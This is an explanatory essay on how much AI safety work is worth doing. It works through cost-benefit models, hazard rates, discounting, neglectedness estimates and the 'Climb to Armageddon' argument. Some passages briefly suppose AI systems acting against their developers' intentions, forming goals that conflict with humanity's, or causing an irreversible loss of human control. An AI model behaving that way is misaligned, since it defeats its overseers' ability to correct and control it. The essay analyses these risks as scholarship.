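# How much AI safety work to do: weighing caution against the benefits of AI development

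## The decision and the quantities it depends on

AI safety work covers the research, testing and precautions that aim to make AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. It also includes the time developers gain for this work by going slower. All of it uses resources that have other uses. An engineer who studies how a model fails could be training a stronger one, and the specialised chips that provide computing capacity, or compute, for her experiments could be serving paying customers. If advanced AI would cure diseases or raise incomes, each month of delay also postpones those gains. The decision is how much money, talent, compute and time to put into safety work, given what else those resources could produce. In 2026 the companies developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, began to dispute its pace openly.

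### Four choices

People who argue about AI safety often mix up four different choices, and settling one may do little to settle the others.

The starkest choice is whether to build advanced AI at all. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) first compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) immediately with never launching it. He then drops the "never" option and asks when to deploy it, since a launch next year may be safer than a launch today. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Houlden (2024) summarizes and extends that paper, adding the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. This brings the question of when to deploy AI into a model that Jones had designed for something closer to the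 question of whether to build it.

How much to spend on safety is a separate question from whether, or how fast, to develop AI. A government could multiply its funding for safety research while development ran at full speed, or slow development down and fund no safety research. The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh, in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), describes a model from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) that illustrates the difference. In the model, even a small chance of catastrophe can justify large investments in safety, but only some parameter values lead people to prefer that nobody develop the technology.

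The remaining choice is how the developer divides its resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that split theirs between speed and safety. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds serving customers as a third use of the same chips. In his scenario, a company at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research (work that makes AI systems more able, whether or not it makes them safer), 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If the company takes another percentage point for safety from the customers' share, new capabilities still arrive on schedule, but taking it from capability research delays them, so the budget decision also affects timing.

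Treating these choices as one leads to bad arguments on both sides. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe might be worth accepting if the only alternative were never to have advanced AI, but not if one more year of work would lower it to 5 percent. Likewise, even a grave danger doesn't justify funding a safety project that would not reduce it.

### Total and marginal benefit

The total benefit of safety work is everything it achieves compared with doing none. Its marginal benefit is what one more unit achieves beyond the work already under way. How much safety work to do depends on the marginal benefit. Effort should grow until the benefit of one more unit no longer exceeds its cost, including whatever the same people and chips would otherwise have produced.

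The table below illustrates the rule with invented numbers. A catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 10 percent probability if nobody does safety work. Each unit of safety work costs $15 billion and removes half as many percentage points of risk as the one before. The expected saving is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability, so taking 4 percentage points off the chance of losing $1 trillion saves an expected $40 billion.

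| Unit of safety work | Catastrophe probability afterwards | Expected saving from this unit | Cost of this unit | Net gain from all units so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | $40 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Second | 4% | $20 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |
| Third | 3% | $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Fourth | 2.5% | $5 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
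| Fifth | 2.25% | $2.5 billion | $15 billion | $2.5 billion |

The first two units of safety work save more than they cost, and each later unit costs more than it saves. Stopping after two would therefore leave society $27.5 billion better off than doing all five. The totals alone don't show this, because the five units together save $77.5 billion and cost $75 billion, which makes the whole programme appear worthwhile.

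How much safety work to buy depends on the size of the possible loss. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the fifth unit saves $25 billion and is well worth buying. The amount also depends on who is deciding. A company that would bear only half of the original $1 trillion loss values the first unit at $20 billion and the second at $10 billion, so it stops after one. The Australian Treasury lecture makes the general point that the marginal benefit of reducing extinction risk is larger for society than for whoever pays for the reduction.

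The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that returns diminish, as many models of safety research assume. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), assumes that half of a company's ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute it receives. Raising that share from 5 percent to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, then multiplies the pace of learning by only 2.74. If safety research instead produced nothing until some method worked, the first few units would look worthless, and following the rule would mean stopping too early. We would have to compare whole programmes rather than individual units.

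The other assumption is that each unit of compute used for safety gives up the same amount of value elsewhere. Gan notes that when the compute would otherwise serve customers, each further unit gives up more value than the last, because customers value a unit of compute more when they have less of it. The stopping point therefore comes earlier, even if the research stays just as productive.

### Hazard rates and how they add up

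The table treats catastrophe as a single event with a single probability. Most models spread the danger over time instead, with a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Over a very short interval the chance of coming through is one minus the hazard rate times the length of the interval. Multiplying these chances together across the whole period gives a survival probability of e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the sum of each hazard rate times the time it lasts. The probability of catastrophe is the remainder:

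P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding the monthly figures gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe that ends everything can happen only once. The error grows with the cumulative hazard. Ten years at the same rate give a cumulative hazard of 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent, whereas addition would give 120 percent, which is impossible. For the same reason, a hazard rate can exceed 1. In Gan's scenario it reaches 1.20 a month at the end of the most dangerous period, and a full month at that rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

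The formula also shows how much a proportional cut in the hazard lowers the probability. Gan's scenario starts from a probability of 75 percent, a judgment he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Other forecasters put it much lower. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Safety work that halves the hazard throughout lowers the probability to 50 percent, a cut of 25 percentage points. Starting from 10 percent, the same halving cuts it by about 5 points. People who disagree about the level of danger will therefore disagree about the marginal benefit of safety work, even when they agree on how well it works.

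If the annual risk of a catastrophe that ends civilization never falls, such a catastrophe will eventually happen, however small the risk is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that civilization has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if this risk, added up over all future years, stays finite, which requires the annual risk to approach zero. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is less than one in 20,000.

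These authors define catastrophe differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and in Bostrom's simplest model everyone dies at once. Comparing their probabilities can therefore be misleading.

### State risk and transition risk

Whether going slower reduces danger depends on where the danger comes from. State risk accumulates with time spent in a situation, while transition risk, which some writers call "step risk", comes from taking a step forward, however long the step takes. Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*.

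Bostrom illustrates both kinds of risk with a heart patient. Untreated coronary disease is a state risk because the chance of a fatal heart attack is small on any one day but accumulates over time. Bypass surgery is a transition risk because the patient faces it during the operation, and it does not grow with the time spent deciding. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon makes sense only if it reduces the risk of surgery by more than the disease adds in the meantime.

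The cumulative hazard is the state hazard accumulated before the transition plus the transition hazard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that living with today's technology carries a state hazard of 0.2 percent a month and that moving to the next generation of AI carries a total transition hazard of 0.10. If the move comes after 12 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.024 + 0.10 = 0.124, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11.7 percent. If it comes after 24 months and nobody has used the extra time, the cumulative hazard is 0.148 and the probability is 13.8 percent, so delay alone increases the risk. But if safety work during the extra year halves the transition hazard, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.098 and the probability to 9.3 percent.

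AI can pose both state risk and transition risk. In Gan's model, state risk arises because a deployed system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. Transition risk comes from training a stronger system with unknown properties. A pause in training stops transition risk for as long as the pause lasts, but state risk continues. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge lowers both risks in the same proportion, so a pause can reduce the danger from systems already in use and from their successors.

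### Putting a value on the outcomes

Whether a risk is worth taking depends on the value of the possible outcomes as well as their probabilities. The usual method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total, called its expected value. This requires defensible probabilities, which may not exist for unprecedented events. The Australian Treasury lecture acknowledges this difficulty but keeps the method, arguing that without it there would be no disciplined way to account for a loss on the scale of extinction.

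Calculating expected value also requires a scale, and money is a poor one because an additional $1,000 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists describe this with the curvature of utility, which is how quickly additional consumption loses value as a person has more of it. A common formula sets utility at c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where c is consumption and a higher θ means stronger curvature. At θ = 1, utility is instead the logarithm of consumption, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At θ = 2, the first doubling adds half of all the wellbeing that unlimited growth in consumption could add, so someone with those preferences will not accept much risk of death for any amount of growth. Growiec and Prettner find this pattern in a version of their model where faster growth raises the extinction hazard up to some maximum. When θ is above 1, a planner acting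 for society tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When θ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more. The same reasoning applies to length of life if a person's thousandth additional year is worth less to them than the first.

Discounting gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones, at a yearly rate. At 3 percent, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Similar rates are normal for streams of income, but they give strange results for lives. In an example from the Australian Treasury lecture, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now at a rate of 5 percent. A high rate can favour either caution or speed, because it shrinks both the future that a catastrophe would destroy and the distant gains that might justify running the risk.

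To compare deaths with dollars, governments use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people give up for small cuts in their own risk of dying. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example in which 100,000 people each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, which implies that cutting one person's risk by 1 in 1,000 is worth $14,200. Economists have also applied the measure to AI risk, where it fits less well because it describes small changes in risk. Few people, for example, could pay $14.2 million to escape certain death.

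The last quantity depends on a moral judgment about whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, the only interests that matter are those of people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. The impersonal view also counts the good lives of people who would exist only if humanity survived. The choice between these views can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Suppose, very generously, that AI's arrival would prevent all of them. Counting only deaths among the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a year's delay would be justified if it cut the probability of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. If extinction would also prevent 8 trillion future lives, and those lives count equally, a cut of less than a thousandth of a percentage point would be enough.

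## Why more safety work is usually assumed to be better

Many people who worry about AI assume that more safety work is better because of the argument from stakes. If trillions of future lives depend on humanity's survival, even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction outweighs a year of lost progress. They often add the argument from neglectedness, which is that few people do safety work, so one more researcher should make an unusually large difference. Both arguments have force, but people use them to defend conclusions of very different strength.

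### Three claims

The weakest conclusion, which we can call the marginal claim, is that more safety work would be worth doing at today's level of effort. The unlimited claim is that more would be worth doing at any level of effort. The priority claim is that safety should come before every other aim. Someone can accept the priority claim and reject the unlimited one, because putting safety first is no reason to do work that no longer reduces any risk.

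The claim that AI companies should do more safety work than they do now is common. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, is disturbed by the gap between what the companies invest in safety staff and what they spend on stronger systems. A survey of company publications, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), opens with its author's opinion that safety's share of research should be "very high". Neither writer claims that more safety work is always better.

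In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), the computer scientists Hendrycks and Mazeika come closer to the unlimited claim. They measure reliability in "nines": a 90 percent chance of success is one nine, 99 percent is two, and a probability of success p is −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. They argue that some level of reliability is good enough for ordinary risks, but that humanity cannot tolerate even one existential catastrophe. If such catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each additional nine cuts the rate to a tenth and makes civilization last ten times longer on average. They conclude that the returns to more nines do not diminish steeply.

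That point concerns the benefit of reliability rather than effort. If each nine took a hundred times as much work as the last, the return on the work would still fall steeply. The tenfold gain also requires other dangers to be small. Suppose AI and everything else each carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of ending civilization. Civilization's expected lifetime is then 500 years. Adding a nine of reliability to AI extends it to about 909 years, and adding another extends it only to about 990. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire, so they don't hold that every addition to safety work is good.

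A related view is that anything that brings advanced AI closer is bad, which would make every delay welcome. Hobbhahn and Räuker describe this view and three others in *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*. A second group accepts some acceleration as a side effect of doing safety research on the best models, and a third wants safety-minded developers to push ahead so that they control the technology. The people most in favor of acceleration expect AI to be good and want it as soon as possible. Hobbhahn and Räuker don't adopt any of these views, and they find none of the first three clearly superior.

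Bostrom (2003) famously makes the priority claim in *Astronomical Waste*, writing that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, who want to maximize total wellbeing and count future people equally. Existential risk here means extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, from any cause. His conclusion therefore applies to AI safety work only to the extent that AI causes the risk and the work reduces it.

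Bostrom later turned the idea into a rule called maxipok. Under this rule, as the research organization Forethought explains in *Beyond Existential Risk*, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject the rule as an overriding priority. One reader points out in a comment on *Against Maxipok* that Bostrom had offered maxipok as a rule of thumb at best.

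### The argument from stakes

*Astronomical Waste* opens with an apparent argument for speed. Bostrom observes that the energy of other stars goes to waste while civilization stays on Earth. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of about 10^13 stars that includes our galaxy. Computers built around one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17, so the supercluster could run about 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses about 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 per second. Even with only biological humans, at 10 billion per star, the loss exceeds 10 trillion potential lives per second.

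Bostrom argues that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, because extinction would forfeit the whole future and a delay only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The phrase "astronomical waste" in his title refers to the loss from delay, though later writers usually use it for the loss from extinction, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*.

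Bostrom doesn't set out the calculation, but a simple model reproduces his figure. Let p be the probability that humanity survives to use these resources, T the number of years they would last and v the value of each year's use. The expected value of the future is then pvT. Suppose that waiting D years raises the survival probability by Δ. The stars burn out on the same date as before, so the expected value becomes (p + Δ)v(T − D). The two options are equally good when

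(p + Δ)(T − D) = pT, which gives D = TΔ/(p + Δ)

If the survival probability rises from 90 to 91 percent and T is a billion years, D is about 11 million years, and any shorter delay is worth accepting. For the same T, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it raises the probability of survival by about one in a billion.

The value of a year, v, has dropped out of the formula. It makes no difference to the exchange rate whether the future holds 10^38 people at a time or ten billion. The result depends heavily on how long the future lasts:

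| Years the future could last | Longest delay worth accepting to raise survival from 90 to 91 percent |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 11 years |
| 1 million | 11,000 years |
| 1 billion | 11 million years |

The population estimates matter when the alternative to safety work is something other than faster AI development. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets has to compare future lives with present ones, and that comparison depends heavily on whether survival would bring trillions of people into existence.

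The billion-year row assumes that additional good lives add value in proportion to their number, that a year in the distant future counts as much as this one, and that a civilization that survives the present danger will last a billion years. Bostrom relaxes the first assumption, requiring only that some significant part of what is good adds up in this way, but the other two are easier to challenge.

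### The argument from neglectedness

The argument from neglectedness starts from diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the most promising projects and later arrivals choose from what remains. A common assumption is that risk reduction, R, grows with the logarithm of effort:

R(x) = k ln x, so the marginal return is k/x

Here x is the amount of safety work and k measures how tractable the problem is. Every doubling of effort reduces risk by the same amount, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The marginal return is a tenth as large in a field ten times larger. If each doubling cuts the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, then adding 100 researchers cuts it by about 0.13 points in a field of 1,100 and about 0.013 points in a field of 11,000.

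One justification for the logarithm is uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose the effort needed to solve it is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 100,000. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same chance of success. The formula can only describe a middle range of effort, because k ln x grows without limit and no one can remove more risk than exists. Returns diminish more slowly under some other curves. With square-root returns, which Gan assumes for compute, the marginal return in a field ten times larger is about 32 percent of what it was.

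In 2025 the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time at organizations active in AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These are rough estimates that miss many academics and include only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson counted about 200 at OpenAI, and about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together. That is 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. The rest include salespeople and lawyers, so the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers must be higher than that.

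Funding is growing faster than staff. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 list of philanthropic funders, add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder, accounts for $400 million of the first total and $1 billion of the second. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The list also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Olson says only that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error next to investment in capabilities. Better data may come from the AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes compute allocation among the measures it offers the public.

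Research papers show the steepest rise. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers made up 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019, 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, so the shares are approximate. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety's share of all AI research at about 2 percent for 2018 to 2023. That is higher than the conferences' share in those years, but the Observatory defined safety very broadly.

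Some of the growth in AI safety papers comes from research whose purpose has changed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety topic and became a standard step in building chatbots. Papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. Counting them all as safety work overstates how crowded the field is.

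The table shows the logarithmic formula applied to each measure. The measures overlap because money pays for the people who write papers, so their effects should not be multiplied together.

| Measure of the safety field | Earlier | Later | Marginal return left, as a share of the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalent staff | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 36% |
| Philanthropic funding | $0.55 billion (2025) | $1.8 billion (2026, expected) | 31% |
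| Papers at three conferences | 101 (2023) | 744 (2025) | 14% |

By these measures, the argument from neglectedness has lost about two thirds to six sevenths of its strength within a few years. A donor who judged AI safety slightly better than the next cause in 2022 should reconsider, but one who judged it fifty times better has no reason to switch causes because of this decline alone.

Two things complicate that conclusion. Stronger AI systems may create new problems for safety researchers to solve, which would raise k and offset some of the crowding. The formula also leaves out how small safety research is relative to capability research. A 3 percent share is alarming if safety has to keep pace with capabilities, but a field can also be small because it has few useful projects, in which case k is small too.

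### If the danger continues

The argument from stakes assumes that humanity, having survived the present danger, will last for an extremely long time. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), asks what follows if high risk continues instead. In his simplest model every century has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. Surviving this century secures its own value and the chance of later ones, worth v/r in total. Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk unchanged. The probability of survival rises by fr, so the gain is

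fr × v/r = fv

The value of removing a given share of this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Even eliminating all of it gains only one century's worth of value, because the next century is just as dangerous. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting it by one percentage point removes a twentieth of it and gains the equivalent of five years of civilization. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk tends to reduce the value of safety work, although people usually take it as a reason to value that work more.

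Defenders of the argument from stakes reply that we live in an unusually dangerous period, a "time of perils" that will end. If the risk falls to 0.01 percent per century from next century onwards, surviving this one is worth 10,000 centuries of value, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains 100 centuries. Most of that gain depends on the risk falling soon. If it stayed at 20 percent per century for ten more centuries, humanity would have only an 11 percent chance of reaching the safe period.

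The defenders have some hope that risk will fall because a safely built superintelligence might prevent wars, engineered pandemics and later AI accidents. Humanity would then face most of the danger only once, during the transition. Thorstad questions the assumption that risk will fall that far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner showed that civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the annual risk approaches zero, and preventing one AI catastrophe does not bring that about by itself. The two sides disagree about technology and institutions centuries from now, and neither has much evidence for its forecast.

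Thorstad's objection removes most of the astronomical value of safety work but leaves its large value to people alive today. Cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, so a government could justify funding safety work on standard cost-benefit grounds without counting future generations.

### Discounting

Discounting has much the same effect as a permanent hazard, because it shrinks the value of later years. At a discount rate δ, postponing an endless stream of benefits by D years multiplies its value by e^(−δD). The longest acceptable delay becomes

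D = ln(1 + Δ/p)/δ

If survival rises from 90 to 91 percent, the longest worthwhile delay is 11 years at an annual discount rate of 0.1 percent, 13 months at 1 percent and less than five months at 3 percent. Without discounting, the billion-year future justified a wait of 11 million years, but at these rates it hardly affects the result.

Bostrom says his conclusion can accommodate some discounting. Preserving his 10-million-year exchange rate would require a discount rate of about a ten-millionth of one percent a year. His broader conclusion, that reducing risk matters more than delays of years or decades, holds at somewhat higher rates if the cut in risk is large enough.

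The main reply is that future wellbeing shouldn't be discounted the way income is. Economists discount future income partly because people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will help them less. That reason doesn't apply to a life or a year of suffering, and utilitarians commonly regard discounting moral goods as inappropriate. The reply is persuasive about wellbeing itself, but we still need to discount for the possibility that humanity won't be there to enjoy the benefits, which brings back Thorstad's problem.

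### The cost to people now alive

Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, objects that supporters of a pause give too little weight to the people it would harm. Delaying AI would delay medical progress, and some patients would die before the treatments arrived. He argues that when a calculation includes more than 10^23 potential people, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing. He would reject a moral view with that consequence even if AI were more dangerous than he believes. His case for speed is a separate argument, which he says depends largely on the risk being low.

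*Astronomical Waste* also considers living people, in a part that its admirers quote less often. Bostrom writes that, on a person-affecting view, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a disaster comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it would be very important but would not override every other aim. He adds that some living people could survive long enough to enjoy vastly longer lives. They would then lose more from extinction, but also from delay, because they might die of old age before that became possible. Anyone who holds this view has to balance speed against safety, and Bostrom takes up that calculation in his 2026 paper on timing.

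The strength of the objection depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. The earlier threshold for a year's delay, a 0.8-point cut in the probability of extinction, assumes that AI would prevent all deaths. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, a 0.08-point cut would justify the delay. Longer lifespans barely change these thresholds, because someone who dies waiting for AI loses the same long future as someone who dies in a catastrophe.

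Critics of Barnett's position add that fast development could hurt living people in other ways, such as by causing mass unemployment or concentrating power before governments can respond. Medical progress that doesn't depend on superintelligence would also reduce the number who die waiting. Others argue that slowing research only withholds a benefit, and that the disease does the harm. Barnett answers that a government that forces companies to stop is more like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating. That exchange is about blame, but a calculation of expected lives has to include the patients who die waiting, whoever is responsible.

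His objection applies to delay, but not to much other safety work. For example, a philanthropist who hires safety researchers with money that would otherwise have gone to an art museum does not postpone any cures.

### Which claim each argument supports

Stakes and neglectedness can be combined in one formula. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth V, each unit of safety work costs c and returns are logarithmic, the last unit worth buying is the one for which kV/x = c. The best size for the field is therefore

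x = kV/c

Suppose k is 0.01, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a researcher costs $500,000 a year. The best size for the field is then 20,000 researchers, far more than it has now. These inputs are invented, and if k were 0.0001, the best size would be 200. Together, the two arguments support the marginal claim as long as safety work is productive enough. When the stakes are high, a low level of productivity is enough, but the arguments cannot establish that safety work is productive.

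The same formula counts against the claim that more safety work is always better. For any finite stakes V, the best size for the field is finite, and doubling V only doubles it. Neglectedness is a reason to expand a field while it is small, and that reason weakens as the field grows. High stakes don't support the claim either, because if an additional piece of safety work raised the risk, as some can, higher stakes would make that work more harmful.

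Neglectedness doesn't support the priority claim, because it concerns the value of the next unit of work, not the ranking of aims. The argument from stakes supports the claim only for people who count potential lives equally, discount the future very little and expect risk to become very low. Even they must also assume that nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, a premise MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. If instead humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving and the average surviving future achieves 20 percent of the best possible value, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point adds 0.2 percent of that best value. Raising the average quality of surviving futures by one percentage point, perhaps through better values in AI systems or better institutions, adds 0.9 percent.

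## When additional safety work does not lower risk

High stakes and a small field make safety work valuable only if the work makes a catastrophe less likely, and sometimes it doesn't. Developers are more willing to release a system that seems safe, and some methods that make AI safer also make it more capable. These side effects can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety work.

### Deployment and danger

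Suppose that an AI system can cause a catastrophe only if someone deploys it. The total risk, R, is then

R = d × q

where d is the chance of deployment and q is the chance of catastrophe given deployment. Safety work lowers q, but it may also raise d.

Take a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe once deployed. Its developer is wary and has only a 30 percent chance of deploying it, so the total risk is 6 percent. Safety work then halves the danger to 10 percent. The reassured developer becomes 80 percent likely to deploy, and the total risk rises to 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but the condition behind them is general. If 0 marks the values before the safety work and 1 the values after it, total risk rises whenever

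d₁/d₀ > q₀/q₁

In the example, the chance of deployment grows by a factor of 2.67 while the danger falls by a factor of 2. Total risk would have stayed the same if the chance of deployment had risen only to 60 percent.

Since d cannot exceed 1, total risk after the safety work is at most q₁. Work that cut the danger below 6 percent would therefore have lowered total risk no matter how willing the developer became to deploy. Halving the danger also lowers total risk if deployment was already more than 50 percent likely, as it might be when a rival is about to release a similar system. The objection applies mainly to systems that developers would otherwise hold back.

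Developers tie deployment to safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies have published or announced frameworks describing how they plan to test, monitor and control their most capable models before deployment. Each test a model passes removes a reason to hold it back. Because developers bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe, they may deploy at a higher risk than society should accept. Suppose a developer deploys any system with a risk below 10 percent, although society should accept no more than 1 percent. The developer would withhold a system with a 20 percent risk. If safety work cut that risk to 9 percent, the developer would deploy the system, and total risk would rise from zero to 9 percent. Society should welcome the release only if much more work brought the risk down to 1 percent or less.

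A higher total risk can be worth accepting. In the first example, the chance of a successful deployment rises from 24 to 72 percent while the chance of catastrophe rises by 2 points. That is worth it unless the catastrophe is more than 24 times as bad as success is good, which extinction could well be. A developer that judged the risk correctly and counted everyone's losses could never do worse by having a safer system available, because it could choose not to deploy the system.

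### A Climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a more radical case in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They argue that a safety measure can be harmful even when it does exactly what it should, which is to postpone failure. Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Without it she breaks a few bones, and with it she may die, so we shouldn't give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

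- **Certain Failure:** AI will eventually suffer a safety failure, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- **Common Decency:** we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

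It follows that we should not provide the safety measures, but the argument doesn't apply to all precautions. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ, the damage AI can do grows at a rate g, and only the first failure counts. If λ is greater than g, the expected damage is λ/(λ − g) times the damage a failure would do today. If the potential damage doubles every two years, g is about 0.35 per year. At a rate of one failure a year, the expected damage is then 1.5 times today's, and halving the failure rate raises it to 3.3 times today's.

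That calculation takes Certain Failure for granted. The results change if the danger ends after ten years, for example because someone finds a lasting solution:

| Failures per year | Chance of a failure within ten years | Expected damage, as a multiple of a failure today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.8 |

Modest improvements in safety increase the expected damage, while very large ones reduce it. Here the failure rate has to fall about fiftyfold before the expected damage returns to its starting level.

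The best reply to Certain Failure is therefore that safety only has to be very good until the danger passes. Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety will improve faster than danger "Optimistic Optimism", and doubt it for several reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable the measures can become. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, while almost any use of great power can do damage. AI could help with safety as it grows stronger, but if safety and danger are closely matched, even a brief lapse could be disastrous. These reasons suggest that a fiftyfold improvement would be hard, but they don't show that failure is certain.

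Two of the three philosophers have also examined how humanity might avoid destruction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss four "survival stories". In two of them, something stops AI from becoming extremely powerful. In another, AI becomes that powerful but humanity aligns it with human values. They question whether alignment will succeed, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with ours. Svarc replies that they haven't substantiated the claim that extremely powerful systems would conflict destructively with humanity. Certain Failure is easier to believe than the claim in dispute, because it requires only 10,000 deaths rather than the destruction of humanity.

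*Getting Worse* is open to two objections. The first is that the damage from an AI failure may have a maximum. Once a system could kill everyone, a later failure kills no more people than an earlier one, and the delay gives everyone extra years of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a maximum would limit their argument to systems that can't yet kill everyone, although they suggest that an AI could do worse than kill us all.

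The second objection is that later failures matter as well as the first. In an example from the paper, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but it also saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a challenge to Comparison, but it is a more direct objection to Getting Worse, because the world is better off even though the first attack is deadlier. They answer that destroying the village might prompt precautions that save the town. They add that AI that seems safe attracts funding, which could make the final catastrophe happen sooner. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether small disasters lead people to prevent large ones.

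Some measures also reduce the damage of a fall. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall by grabbing them. They concede that the handles could be a great idea. AI defences that strengthen as AI does would work the same way. However, Cappelen and colleagues expect repairing damage to be harder than causing it.

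The most effective reply to Comparison is that slowing development can postpone failure without making AI more powerful. In the forum thread *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, a reader objects that the paper overlooks the central safety measure under discussion, which is to pause or halt. A pause adds no power, just as a climber who stops at four feet gains no height while she waits. This assumes that developers do not store up advances during the pause and release them all at once afterwards.

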